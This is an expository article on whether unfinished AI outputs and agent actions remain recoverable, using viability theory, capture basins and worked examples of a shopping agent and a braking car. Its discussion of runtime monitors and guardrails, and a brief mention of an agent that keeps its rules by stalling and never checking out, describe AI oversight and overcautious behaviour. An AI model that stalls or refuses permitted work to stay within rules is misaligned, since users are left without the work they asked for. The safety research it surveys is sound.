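# Whether an unfinished AI output or action can still end acceptably: recoverability and viability theory

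## Why an unfinished output can look safe and already be lost

An unfinished answer, program or errand is recoverable if there is still an acceptable way to complete it. It can stop being recoverable well before anything visibly goes wrong. Since about 2025, researchers have used mathematics from control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and thermostats, to study recoverability in AI systems that write text and act on people's behalf.

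An online shopping cart is enough to show the problem. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, simulated a shop in which an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, takes over a cart of up to ten items. The agent may remove at most five of them before checkout, and the order must not cost more than $50. Take some made-up prices: five items at $12 and five at $6, for a total of $90. An agent that removes the five dear items ends with a $30 order. An agent that starts with the cheap ones gets this:

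| Cheap items removed | Cart total | Removals left | Lowest total still possible at checkout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $90 | 5 | $30 |
| 1 | $84 | 4 | $36 |
| 2 | $78 | 3 | $42 |
| 3 | $72 | 2 | $48 |
| 4 | $66 | 1 | $54 |
| 5 | $60 | 0 | $60 |

The cart total falls with every click, which looks like steady progress towards the budget, but the lowest total still possible is rising. After removing three cheap items, the agent can still bring the total down to $48 by using both remaining clicks on $12 items. If it removes a fourth cheap item instead, it can no longer meet the budget, even though it has broken no rule. It has not checked out, it has one removal left, and every click so far was of the type the task calls for. In the simulation, a fairly small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, failed in much this way, with large items still in the cart when its removals ran out.

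A few terms let us apply the example to other tasks. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. In the shop, it includes the number of removals left as well as the contents of the cart, because a $66 cart with two removals left can still come down to $42, while the same cart with one removal left cannot get below $54. An *action* is one click. A *policy* is a rule that chooses the next action from what the agent has observed, such as "remove the most expensive item" or "remove whatever is at the top of the page". The *constraint set* contains the states that are not themselves failures, which here means every cart before checkout and every completed order of $50 or less. A *continuation* is a sequence of actions, with their results, that follows a given state.

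The $66 cart with one removal left is inside the constraint set, but no continuation from it ends in an acceptable order, so it is a *dead end*. Whether a state is a dead end depends on what the agent can do. If the agent could ask the user for another four dollars, this cart could still lead to an acceptable order.

### One token at a time

Text has the same structure because of how language models produce it. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of one. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), uses the phrase "So long and thanks for" as an example, with a model that gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. A procedure then picks one token, for example by drawing at random according to those probabilities or by always taking the most likely one. If it picks "all", the program adds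 that word to the text and runs the model again on the longer version, where "the" now has a probability of 0.77.

The *decoder* is the procedure that turns probabilities into an actual output. (Jurafsky and Martin also use the word for a type of neural network.) The *prefix* is the part of the output already written, and a text generator's state is the prompt plus the prefix. The model and decoder together make up a policy because they determine how the next token is chosen.

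What matters for recoverability is that the model conditions on its own output. Whatever token the decoder picks becomes part of the input for every later one, and plain left-to-right generation has no step for taking it back. Ask who wrote *The Origin of Species* and a model will very probably begin with "Charles" and go on to "Darwin". Suppose chance turns up "Alfred" instead. If the answer may be of any length, little has gone wrong, because the sentence can still run "Alfred Russel Wallace reached the same theory independently, but the author was Charles Darwin". If the user asked for the author's name and nothing else, the answer is beyond saving after one word, and it's a word that no one would think of as harmful. (Whether the model would actually write the longer, rescuing sentence is a separate matter. A continuation can exist and still be very unlikely.)

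An agent's action is itself a string of tokens, such as the number of the button to click, and nothing in the shop changes until that string is complete and the software carries it out. Pandya and colleagues therefore separate token time from physical time. An agent's state is also bigger. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) treats a language-model agent's whole transcript as its natural state. The transcript consists of every prompt, tool call and reply so far, and it grows without limit. Even so, it can leave out things that matter, like the user's bank balance.

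A robot's next state is also harder to predict. Adding a token to a text determines the next prefix exactly, but Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* that a robot's next state depends on its surroundings as well as its command. The same command after the same observations can therefore lead to different states.

### Judging a step and judging what it leaves open

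An ordinary content filter checks whether a step is bad. It compares a prompt or an output with what it has learned from labelled examples of harmful material, and blocks whatever matches. That works well enough for a request for bomb-making instructions, but in the shop there is nothing to match. Removing a $6 item is no more harmful in itself than removing a $12 item, and the two steps differ only in what remains possible afterwards. Catching the wrong removal requires checking whether the step leaves an acceptable way to continue.

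Nguyen and colleagues call the two failures *unsafe shortcuts* and *safe dead ends*. An unsafe shortcut breaks a rule immediately. A safe dead end passes the immediate check but leaves the robot's policy no chance of finishing the task safely, although a different controller might still manage it. A filter that judges single steps can catch the shortcut but not the dead end.

Giving the filter a memory helps with a different problem. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, criticize the rule engines on today's agent platforms for judging each action without any record of earlier ones. In their example, one bank transfer of $4,800 is normal, but five in a row to the same destination are a known pattern of fraud. A filter that kept a history would notice the repeated transfers. It would still miss the problem with the cart, because the history there contains no violation.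 To detect that problem, the filter would have to look ahead and work out what one more removal can achieve.

Refusing is also an action with consequences, so it has to pass the same forward-looking test as any other action. A filter that flags and blocks treats doing nothing as the safe default, and often it is. But Pandya and colleagues describe an agent in charge of a car heading for an obstacle at speed. If the agent declines to steer, the car hits the obstacle.

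Some definitions of harm identify only the point at which the damage is done. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), a response that has become harmful stays harmful whatever tokens follow, much as a robot that has hit an obstacle can't undo the collision. This definition clearly marks when an output has failed, but not the earlier moment when failure became unavoidable. That moment is more useful to know because, until then, a better choice could still have prevented the failure.

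A filter can judge a step with little information beyond the step itself, but judging what the step leaves open also requires information about its consequences, such as the prices, the number of removals left, and how the shop responds to clicks. With ten items, the arithmetic takes seconds. For a long essay or a software job that runs for days, nobody can list all the continuations, so a practical system has to estimate whether a good one exists. A wrong estimate can let through a step that rules out a good ending, or stop work that would have ended well.

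### Where the idea comes from

The founding question of viability theory, a branch of mathematics that the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin began in 1976, is whether an acceptable way to continue still exists. According to *Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011), the field started as an attempt to express mathematically the title of the biologist Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*. "Chance" became a system that may have several possible futures from the same state, and "necessity" became the requirement that the state stay inside a given set at every instant. A figure early in the book shows two starting points inside the set. Every path from the first leaves the set in finite time, while from the second, one path stays inside and another leaves. The $66 cart with a single removal left is like the first point, because it looks no worse than its neighbours but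 has no acceptable way to continue.

Aubin was more interested in economies and living things than in machines. In *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory*, Aubin and Cellina (1982) contrasted the new theory with optimal control, which selects the best path by some criterion. They argued that optimal control presupposes a decision maker who knows the future perfectly and settles the whole path at the outset. Evolving systems have no such decision maker and need only remain "alive" by staying within their constraints. Their main theorem extends an older theorem by Nagumo, which covers systems with only one way to move from each state.

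That modest standard suits unfinished AI outputs well, because they need only an acceptable continuation, not the best possible essay or the cheapest possible order. Engineers had long applied the theory to robots and landing aircraft, and machine learning researchers adopted it from them. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), which is about reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), credits viability theory with the observation that a state that is not itself a failure may still lead inevitably to one.

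Researchers began applying these ideas to language models at about the same time, partly through a related method called reachability analysis, which starts from a set of failures and works backwards to the states that lead to them. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) treated text generation as a dynamical system and trained a monitor to forecast an offensive ending several tokens before it appeared. To their knowledge, no one had previously used reachability analysis to keep a language model safe while it was running. Their monitor predicts how the text will end if no one intervenes, which is a narrower question than whether any policy could still bring it to a good end.

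Work on agents followed within months. Pandya and colleagues built their shopping and driving guardrails on the same control theory. Marín and Chaudhary based a scheme for supervising agents explicitly on Aubin's work, but so far they have offered a theory and an implementation without a quantitative test. Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, applied Aubin's central construction to the software layer between a model and its tools. They also stress that staying within the rules and finishing the job are separate obligations. An agent can keep every rule indefinitely by stalling, as when a shopping agent stays within budget by never checking out and so never gets the user any groceries.

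### What going back can mean

An agent's recovery from a mistake can mean quite different things, depending on how far the mistake has spread. Suppose an agent handling a refund writes $540 instead of $450 in working notes that no one else sees.

At this stage the mistake is only a wrong line of thought. The agent can correct the figure further down, or the software can delete the last few lines and let the model continue from before the mistake, which takes some extra computing time. Evidence suggests this is often worth trying. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) took reasoning runs that had ended in a wrong answer, went back to about the point where each began to fail, and sampled other continuations from the same prefix. In more than 20% of cases, at least one continuation reached the correct answer. This shows that a good continuation existed in those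 cases, but is much weaker evidence of how readily the model would find or recognise it. A run with no successes might still have been recoverable, because sampling covers only a few of the possible continuations.

Now suppose the agent tells the customer that $540 is on its way. The software can delete the message from the screen and from the model's input, but the customer has read it and may have taken a screenshot. Sending the message was a *commitment*, a step that rules out some possible continuations. Every remaining continuation has to make sense to a person who has seen the wrong figure, so the natural repair is a correction and an apology. A program that checks its text before displaying it keeps more options open than one that displays each word as it is generated.

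If the agent pays out the $540, the mistake takes effect in the world. Some effects can be reversed, especially when they stay inside a computer that keeps copies. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that returns an agent's working context and its files to the same earlier checkpoint. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) also restores the environment but keeps what the agent learned on the abandoned branch, so that it may avoid repeating the error. Restoring a checkpoint can't bring back money that has reached someone else's bank account. The agent can ask for $90 back, which is *compensation*, a new action that offsets the old one without restoring the earlier situation.

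Confusing these can cause further damage. Zhang and Liu (2026) warn in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* that a saved state may not be a good place to resume from. For instance, the newest saved version of a document may have failed a required check, while an older, approved version is sound. They also warn that retrying a tool call that may already have taken effect can duplicate the operation. If an agent restores its memory to a point before it paid a customer, it may pay the customer again.

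## Viability kernels and capture basins

In viability theory, the *viability kernel* is the set of states from which an agent can keep the rules forever, and the *capture basin* is the set from which it can finish the job without breaking them.

A toy model of a car heading straight for a wall can illustrate both viability kernels and capture basins. The car's state is a pair (d, v), where d is its distance to the wall and v is its speed, both whole numbers. At each step the driver either keeps the speed or cuts it by 1, and the car then moves forward by the new speed. It can't reverse or accelerate, so once it stops it stays where it is. The constraint set K contains every state with d ≥ 0, so the car may touch the wall but crashes if it would go past it. If d is at most 10 and v at most 4, K has 55 states.

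Suppose the car is 5 units from the wall, moving at speed 4, and has not yet crashed. If the driver brakes at every step, the speed falls to 3, 2 and 1 while the distance falls to 2, 0 and −1, so the car crashes on the third step. Braking later would be worse. If the car starts one unit further back, at (6, 4), the same braking reduces the distance to 3, 1 and 0, and the car stops at the wall.

A car that brakes at every step from speed v travels (v−1) + (v−2) + … + 1 = v(v−1)/2 before it stops, and no other policy stops it in a shorter distance. The driver can therefore keep d ≥ 0 forever if and only if d is at least v(v−1)/2. For v = 4 the minimum is 6, so a car at (5, 4) still satisfies d ≥ 0 but will eventually violate it whatever the driver does.

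### The two definitions

The standard definitions come from *Viability and Capturability*, the central chapter of the textbook *Viability Theory* (Aubin, 2011). For a discrete-time system, they use a set of states, the actions available in each state, a function f(x, u) that gives the next state when the agent takes action u in state x, and the constraint set K. The definition of a capture basin also uses a target C inside K.

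- The **viability kernel**, Viab(K), contains every starting state x₀ from which some sequence of actions keeps the state in K at every step, for ever.
- The **capture basin**, Capt(K, C), contains every starting state x₀ from which some sequence of actions brings the state into C after a finite number of steps, without leaving K on the way.

Both definitions ask only whether *some* sequence of actions works. Aubin has another name, the invariance kernel, for the states from which *every* sequence stays in K. For the car, the invariance kernel contains only the stopped cars, because a driver who never brakes hits the wall from any positive speed. The viability kernel is much larger, but membership only means that a good enough driver could avoid the crash. The driver actually at the wheel may not. (Here f also leaves nothing to chance. When outcomes are random, one can ask instead how probable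 recovery is.)

A car outside the kernel can't get back in without crashing first. If it could reach the kernel while staying in K, it could then stay in K forever, so it would already have been in the kernel. *Viability of Future Actions* likewise notes that in reinforcement learning, where some systems carry on after a failure, a path that has left the kernel can return only after visiting a failure state. The last decision that could prevent a crash therefore comes at the edge of the kernel, which may be well before the edge of K.

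### Finding the kernel by deletion

With the car we could guess the answer, since hard braking is obviously the best policy. The general method needs no such guess. It starts with the whole constraint set and repeatedly deletes every state that has no action leading back into what remains:

K₀ = K

Kₙ₊₁ = the states x in Kₙ for which f(x, u) is in Kₙ for at least one action u

The viability kernel algorithm stops when a pass deletes nothing. Aubin credits it to the mathematician Patrick Saint-Pierre. In *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hoelderian Case*, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1993) describe this recursion and note that it stops after finitely many passes on a finite set.

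The table shows the smallest distance that survives each pass, for each speed.

| Speed | At the start | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 | After pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

The first pass removes the states from which the car must crash on the next step. At speed 4, even a braking car moves forward by 3, so the pass removes distances 0, 1 and 2. It keeps (5, 4), because braking leads to (2, 3), which is still in the set. The second pass also keeps (5, 4), but it deletes (2, 3). No move from (5, 4) then stays in the set, so the third pass deletes it. The three passes delete six states, then three, then one. The fourth changes nothing, and 45 of the 55 states remain.

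After n passes, the surviving states are those from which the driver can avoid a crash for at least n more steps. The algorithm deletes (5, 4) on the third pass because even the best driver starting there crashes on the third step. Someone who cares only about the next two steps can get an exact answer from two passes.

The algorithm's result is the kernel, not just some safe set. When the algorithm stops, every remaining state has an action that leads to another remaining state. An agent can keep taking such actions forever without leaving K, so every remaining state is in the kernel.

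The algorithm also never deletes too many states. If D is a subset of K in which every state has an action leading back into D, no pass deletes any state of D. All of D is present at the start, and whenever all of D is present before a pass, each of its states has an action leading to a state that is still there, so the pass keeps them all. The final set therefore contains every such subset. It is also such a subset itself, so it is the largest.

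The viability kernel can be empty. If the car's lowest speed were 1 instead of 0, the car would eventually hit the wall from any starting state, and the algorithm would delete every state. Aubin calls a constraint set with an empty kernel a *repeller*.

In an infinite system, the recursion can keep states that aren't in the kernel. For example, if a player names any whole number and then loses after that many steps, the starting state survives every pass, because for any n the player can name a larger number. Yet no choice lets the player go on for ever, so the starting state isn't in the kernel. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) proves that the recursion converges to the kernel if the constraint set is closed, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and the next state depends continuously on the state and the action. For a state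 that survives every pass, the sets of actions that allow n more safe steps are then non-empty, closed and bounded, and each contains the next, so at least one action belongs to all of them. The game breaks the condition on actions because the numbers have no upper bound.

Wang and Zhang also point out that a later pass of the recursion can still delete a state that was wrongly kept, but a wrongly deleted state never comes back, and its loss can cause other states to be deleted. Suppose a bug deletes (0, 1), the state of a car that is touching the wall and needs to brake once more. Then (1, 2) loses its only safe successor and is deleted on the next pass, followed by (3, 3) and (6, 4), even though a car in any of these states could have stopped in time.

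The kernel determines Aubin's *regulation map*, which lists, for each state in the kernel, the actions whose next state is also in the kernel. At speed 4 and distance 10, the driver may brake or coast. At the same speed and a distance of 6 to 9, the driver may only brake, and below 6 no sequence of actions keeps the car in K. An agent that always picks from the list stays in K forever, however it chooses among the listed actions. In a discrete system, no larger list has that property.

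### Growing the capture basin from the target

Now give the car a job: to stop exactly at the wall, as a driver might at a loading dock. The target C is the single state (0, 0). The recursion for the capture basin starts from the target and adds states:

C₀ = C

Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ together with the states x in K for which f(x, u) is in Cₙ for at least one action u

The first pass adds (0, 1), which can brake to a stop without moving. The second adds (1, 1) and (1, 2), since both can reach (0, 1) in one step. The third adds (2, 1), (2, 2), (3, 2) and (3, 3). A state joins on pass n when n is the smallest number of steps in which it can reach the target. So (6, 4) joins on the fourth pass, and (10, 1), which has to travel all the way to the wall at speed 1, joins on the eleventh. Later passes add no states, and the basin has 35.

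The kernel has 45 states. The ten that are missing from the capture basin are those in which the car has stopped at distances 1 to 10. Every moving car in the kernel can stop at the wall by braking to speed 1, continuing at that speed until it reaches the wall, and braking once more. But a car that has stopped at d = 2 can't accelerate, so it stays safe but never reaches the wall.

The car at (2, 0) is in a *safe dead end*, a state inside the viability kernel but outside the capture basin. This usage is stricter than that of Nguyen and colleagues, who apply the phrase to a single robot policy, because no policy can finish from (2, 0). The car at (5, 4) is also in a dead end, but an unsafe one because it is outside the viability kernel.

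The car reached (2, 0) by braking. At (2, 1) the driver can coast to (1, 1), from which the job is still possible, or brake to (2, 0), from which it isn't. A filter that protects only the viability kernel would allow both moves. A cautious person would probably brake, so caution about crashes doesn't protect against this kind of loss.

The $66 shopping cart with one removal left is also a safe dead end if the agent may leave it open indefinitely. If the shop forces a checkout after an hour, the cart is outside the viability kernel as well, because the deadline makes an unacceptable ending unavoidable.

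Starting from the target ensures that the basin includes only states from which the car can reach the target in a finite number of steps. Starting with all of K and deleting states, but never the target, would give a larger set. A car stopped at d = 2, for example, would never be deleted, because it can stay among the remaining states by staying put. The resulting set would contain every state from which the car can either reach the target or avoid failure forever, and Aubin defines this set separately.

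An agent can also stay inside the finished basin without ever reaching the target, as when a shopping agent with a good cart keeps putting off checkout. To be sure of reaching the target, the agent has to choose actions that lower the number of steps remaining, which is the pass number the recursion has already computed.

### What changes in continuous time

Text comes in tokens and software agents act in separate steps, so the discrete definitions suit them as they stand. Aubin's theory was mostly about systems that move continuously, and so is much of the engineering that grew out of it. There the state has a velocity at each instant instead of a next state, and the agent's choice of action gives it a choice of velocities. Aubin writes this as a *differential inclusion*:

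x′(t) ∈ F(x(t))

where F(x) is the set of velocities available at x. The definitions of the kernel and the basin carry over almost word for word, with "at every step" becoming "at every time t ≥ 0".

The deletion test doesn't carry over, because no next state exists to look up. Its replacement is a condition on directions. A velocity w is *tangent* to K at the point x if, for arbitrarily short times h, moving from x at velocity w for a time h ends at a distance from K that is negligible compared with h. In symbols:

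lim inf (h → 0⁺) of dist(x + hw, K)/h = 0

By the viability theorem, an agent can stay in a closed set K from every starting point in it exactly when every point of K has at least one available velocity that is tangent to K. Every direction counts as tangent at a point in the interior of K, so the condition matters only at the boundary, where it excludes velocities that point outwards. The viability kernel is the largest closed subset of K that itself meets this condition.

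A continuous version of the car illustrates the condition. The driver can now brake at any rate from 0 to 1, and K requires the distance d and speed v to be at least 0. K fails the condition because at d = 0 with any forward speed, every available velocity points into the wall. The kernel is the smaller set of states in K where d is at least v²/2. At speed 4, its edge is at distance 8. Full braking there reduces the distance at a rate of 4 and the speed at a rate of 1, which is the direction of the curve d = v²/2, so the state follows the edge until the car stops at the wall. With any weaker braking, the velocity points out of the kernel.

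One of Aubin's examples shows why the theorem needs conditions on F. A particle must move right at speed 1 whenever it is left of a point c, and left at speed 1 whenever it is right of c. At c it may do either. No path can start at c, because a move in either direction immediately brings the particle to a place where it must be moving the other way. If F also allows all speeds in between, including 0, the particle can rest at c. The theorem therefore requires, among other things, that the available velocities at each point form a closed, bounded set with no gaps.

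For systems with only one velocity at each point, the result is Nagumo's theorem of 1942. *The Method of Characteristics Revisited* (Aubin, 1999) proves it by modifying Euler's method, which traces a path in short straight steps. After each step, the proof moves the state to the nearest point of K. Tangency guarantees that these corrections become negligible as the steps shrink, and the limit is a path of the system that never leaves K.

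To compute a continuous kernel, one usually divides time into steps and space into a grid, then runs the deletion algorithm. The result is approximate. If the continuous car is modeled as changing speed only at fixed intervals and moving at its new speed in between, the safe distance at speed 4 is 6 for intervals of 1, 7 for ½ and 7.5 for ¼, approaching the true value of 8. Saint-Pierre's *Approximation of the viability kernel* (1994) proved that the kernels of suitably chosen discrete systems converge to the continuous one if the available velocities don't change too abruptly from one state to the next.

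Using a grid would also make the algorithm delete viable states, because the exact next state usually falls between grid points. Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre deal with this by enlarging the set of possible next states by a small margin. The margin has to be large enough to include a nearby grid point and small enough that the enlarged system still resembles the real one, two requirements they call "in some sense contradictory".

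Copying a formula unchanged from continuous to discrete time can drastically change the viability kernel. Aubin's example is the logistic equation, a simple model of population growth. In continuous time, x′ = rx(1 − x) keeps every starting value between 0 and 1 inside that range, however large the growth rate r is, so the kernel is the whole interval. In discrete time, the rule sets the next value to rx(1 − x). With r = 5, a starting value of ½ leaves the range in one step, going to 1.25, and the kernel shrinks to a Cantor set, a fractal set that contains no intervals.

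### The safety value function

Membership in the kernel is a yes-or-no matter, but it is often useful to know by how much a state is safe. Let ℓ(x) be the margin to failure in state x, positive or zero inside K and negative outside. For the car, ℓ is just the distance d, and a negative d records how far past the wall the car would have gone. The *safety value function* is the best worst moment that any policy can achieve:

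V(x) = the maximum, over all policies, of the minimum of ℓ(xₜ) over all steps t ≥ 0, starting from x₀ = x

In a finite system, V(x) ≥ 0 exactly when x is in the viability kernel, because a policy stays in K forever if and only if its smallest margin is at least 0. For the car, V(d, v) = d − v(v−1)/2, which is −1 at (5, 4), 0 at (6, 4) and 4 at (10, 4). At (10, 4), the wall could be 4 units closer and the driver could still stop.

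The value function satisfies a *Bellman equation*, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states one step later:

V(x) = min { ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

We can derive the formula for V by splitting the smallest margin along a path into the margin now and the smallest margin from the next step onwards. The agent can't change the margin now, so it does best by choosing the action whose next state has the highest value. V is the smaller of that value and the margin now. At (10, 4), coasting leads to (6, 4), which has value 0, and braking leads to (7, 3), which has value 4. The margin now is 10, so V = min{10, 4} = 4.

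Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a Bellman equation that adds up rewards over time. This equation keeps only the worst moment, so comfortable driving earlier can't make up for a crash.

One can solve the equation by starting with V₀ = ℓ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. This is equivalent to the deletion algorithm, because the states with Vₙ ≥ 0 are exactly those that survive n passes. At (5, 4), the successive values are 5, 2, 0 and −1, and the value turns negative on the pass that deletes the state.

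The starting point matters because the equation can have more than one solution. If no margin in the system is below −10, a function equal to −10 everywhere also satisfies the equation, but it would put every state outside the kernel. Starting from ℓ and working downwards finds the largest solution, which is the right one for the same reason that the kernel is the largest set of its kind.

False solutions cause problems in machine learning, where a program adjusts its estimates from an arbitrary starting point. A common remedy is to discount the future, giving later steps less weight so that the equation has only one solution. According to Wang and Zhang, some discounted versions change what the value means, so the threshold for calling a state safe no longer marks the kernel exactly. The values can also shrink as the horizon grows. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash 500 steps away has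 less than 1% of the weight of a crash now. Wang and Zhang cite recent work that keeps a single solution without changing the value's meaning, though its numerical version needs a known model of the system. They instead return to the deletion recursion and train a classifier to give a yes or no at each horizon, which avoids the shrinking values.

Even an exact V does not measure whether an agent can finish its task. The car stopped at (2, 0), a safe dead end, has a value of 2, while the car at (0, 1), which can succeed by braking once, has a value of 0. A driver at (2, 1) who picked the action with the higher safety value would brake and end up in that dead end. V can therefore limit what an agent may do, but maximizing it is a poor way to choose among the remaining actions.

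### Why exact computation becomes infeasible

The car has 55 states and two actions, so a person could run the algorithm on paper. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points for each variable, two variables give 10,000 states, four give 100 million and six give a trillion. Even at one byte per state, the table for six variables takes up a terabyte, and each pass has to check every surviving state against its possible actions. Aubin puts the practical limit for grid methods at about four or five dimensions. Storing the regulation map takes more space still, because it needs an entry for each combination of state and action.

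An alternative to the table is to try sequences of actions from the one state that matters. Aubin calls these shooting methods and notes that they need far less memory but a great deal of time. Even with two actions per step, there are more than a million sequences of 20 steps. A successful finite simulation also can't prove that a state is viable forever, since failure may come just after the simulation stops. In a finite system, if the path returns to a state it has already visited, the agent can repeat the loop indefinitely, which proves that the state is viable. In a continuous or very large system, the path may never return to an earlier state.

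For a text generator, the capture basin is the more useful set, with acceptable finished outputs as the target. Text is easier than driving in one respect, because a prefix only gets longer and so no state repeats. A single backward sweep from the finished outputs would therefore determine which prefixes are in the basin. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible outputs of 100 tokens, too many for any computer to list.

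The car example avoids all this because a formula can replace the table. The rule d ≥ v(v−1)/2 works as well for a million speeds as for five. Some other systems allow a similar shortcut by treating all prefixes with the same possible continuations as a single state. Without such structure, engineers approximate the kernel, often with a neural network trained on examples.

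## Recoverable by which policy, against what, and how likely

A state belongs to the viability kernel or the capture basin if some sequence of actions works from it. This test separates a shopping cart that somebody could still fix from one that nobody could. It doesn't show whether the agent now doing the shopping will fix the cart, whether the cart could still be fixed after a price change, or how likely a fix is.

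### One car, several answers

Suppose the car from the previous section is moving at speed 4, and we allow as much road as we like. How far it must be from the wall to count as recoverable depends on the driver and the brakes.

| Driver and brakes | Smallest recoverable distance |
|---|---|
| Best possible driver, perfect brakes | 6 |
| Driver who brakes only once the wall is within 5 units, perfect brakes | none |
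| Best driver, brakes that may fail once at any moment | 10 |
| Best driver, each braking attempt fails with probability 0.1, 90% chance of stopping required | 10 |
| The same, 99% chance required | 14 |
| Best driver, brakes that may fail any number of times, success required whatever happens | none |

The late driver is still moving at speed 4 when the wall comes within 5 units, but stopping from that speed takes 6 units. A car 100 units away is therefore certain to crash with this driver, even though it is well inside the viability kernel. *Recoverability by the running policy* depends on what the actual driver will do. Once the policy is fixed, only outside events can vary, and the safe states form an invariance kernel. In *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013), this kernel allows for every disturbance instead of every choice by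 the driver.

*Robust recoverability* requires one policy that works against every disturbance in a stated set. A failed brake leaves the speed unchanged for a step, so a failure at speed 4 uses 4 extra units, and the driver needs 6 + 4 = 10. The answer changes with the set of disturbances, as the last row of the table shows. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) computes a robust kernel by working backwards one step at a time, which assumes that past disturbances never restrict future ones. "At most one failure" violates that assumption, but recording in the state whether the brakes have already failed fixes the problem.

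*Probabilistic recoverability* requires only a good enough chance. Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, define the stochastic viability kernel at confidence level β as the states from which some policy keeps to the constraints with probability at least β, up to a final time T. They find the best achievable probability, V, by starting with V(T, x) = 1 for every x in K and working backwards:

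V(t, x) = max over u of the average of V(t+1, next state), for x in K

V(t, x) = 0, for x outside K

At (6, 4), all four braking attempts have to work, so V is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With four more units of road, braking can fail once at speed 4, or several times at lower speeds, and V rises to about 95%.

A policy that works against every disturbance also works with probability 1, so it meets any lower threshold. If a policy has any positive probability of success, a good continuation exists. Some policy can also achieve whatever the running policy can. None of these implications holds in reverse. Even success with probability 1 doesn't guarantee robustness: on an endless road, a driver with unreliable brakes will eventually stop with probability 1, but the brakes could fail every time. Doyen and De Lara note that robustness and success with probability 1 are equivalent when the possible scenarios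 can be listed and each has a positive probability.

### Who moves first

Robustness also depends on whether the agent sees a disturbance before choosing its action. Cardaliaguet, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1994), in *Some algorithms for differential games with two players and one target*, describe a game between Victor, who wants to keep the state inside K, and Ursule, who wants to drive it out. Aubin (1988) had already studied such games in *Victory and Defeat in Differential Games*. The *discriminating kernel* is the largest closed subset of K in which Victor can answer every move by Ursule with one that keeps the state in the subset. In discrete time, the deletion algorithm finds this kernel if it keeps a state only when Victor has such an answer to each of Ursule's moves.

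Victor has an advantage here because he sees Ursule's move before choosing his own. If he has to choose first, he needs a single move that is good against all of hers. The states from which he can always find one form a smaller set, the *leadership kernel*.

Suppose a cart totals $60 and the agent can remove one more item. The two most expensive items cost $10 each, and the shop may raise the price of one of them by $2. If the agent sees the increase before choosing what to remove, it can remove the $12 item and pay $50. If it has to choose first, the shop can raise the price of the remaining $10 item, and the order comes to $52.

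*Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) explains that in continuous time a controller can react to a disturbance almost at once, so it loses little by acting first. In discrete time, the cautious assumption is that the disturbance comes after the controller acts, which is the right assumption for an agent that clicks a button and only then sees what the page has done.

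The opponent can also represent numerical error. Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, computed a kernel on a grid of states for miniature race cars and treated the rounding error as the opponent's move. This extended the guarantee from the grid points to the states around them. The cars drove more safely, but their lap times were slightly longer.

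### Acting on what the agent can see

So far the policy could use the full state. Now the car is in thick fog and has to stop exactly at the wall. It is moving at speed 1, and the wall is either 1 or 2 units away. Both states are in the capture basin, but the driver must coast once before braking if the wall is 1 unit away, and twice if it is 2. Because the driver can't see which distance is right, no plan works for both.

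Sometimes a single plan does work. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot flying towards a wall with two doors, one at altitudes between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. The robot gets one altitude reading, which is either exactly 1 too high or exactly 1 too low, and never learns which. A reading of 1.5 means that it is at 0.5 or 2.5. Both altitudes lie inside a door, so the robot can fly straight on without knowing which is true. If the reading is outside the range 1 to 2, the robot can steer until the reading, adjusted for its movements, is within that range.

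If the upper door were between 3 and 4 instead, the robot would have no safe plan. Its two possible altitudes are always 2 apart, and no two altitudes that far apart both line up with a door. A robot that knew its altitude could still get through from every starting point.

The robot needs a memory because its later observations carry no information about altitude. The classical method replaces the state with a *belief*, the set of all states that fit the observations so far, and looks for a policy that is safe for every state in the set. There can be far more beliefs than states. The 55-state car has about 36 quadrillion possible beliefs. Pan and colleagues avoid listing them by first learning what the controller has to remember, and their program solved 29 of 30 test problems. When probabilities matter too, a belief becomes a probability distribution over states, as in *Approximate Safety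 Verification and Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2014).

An agent with full information can do anything it could do with limited observations, so recoverability from observations implies recoverability with full information. How much recoverability an agent loses when its observations are limited depends on the task. If the driver in the fog only wants to avoid a crash, the fog makes no difference, because braking hard is right at every distance.

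### Three right steps

A language model's policy depends partly on the choice of decoder. Suppose a model is partway through a calculation and can reach an acceptable answer only by taking three right steps in a row. Any wrong step ruins the answer. At each point, the model gives the right step a probability of 0.1 and some wrong step a higher one.

| Decoder | Sampled steps | Chance of success |
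|---|---|---|
| Always takes the likeliest step | 3 | 0 |
| Samples one ordinary continuation | 3 | 0.1% |
| Samples 20 complete continuations and keeps a correct one | 60 | 2% |
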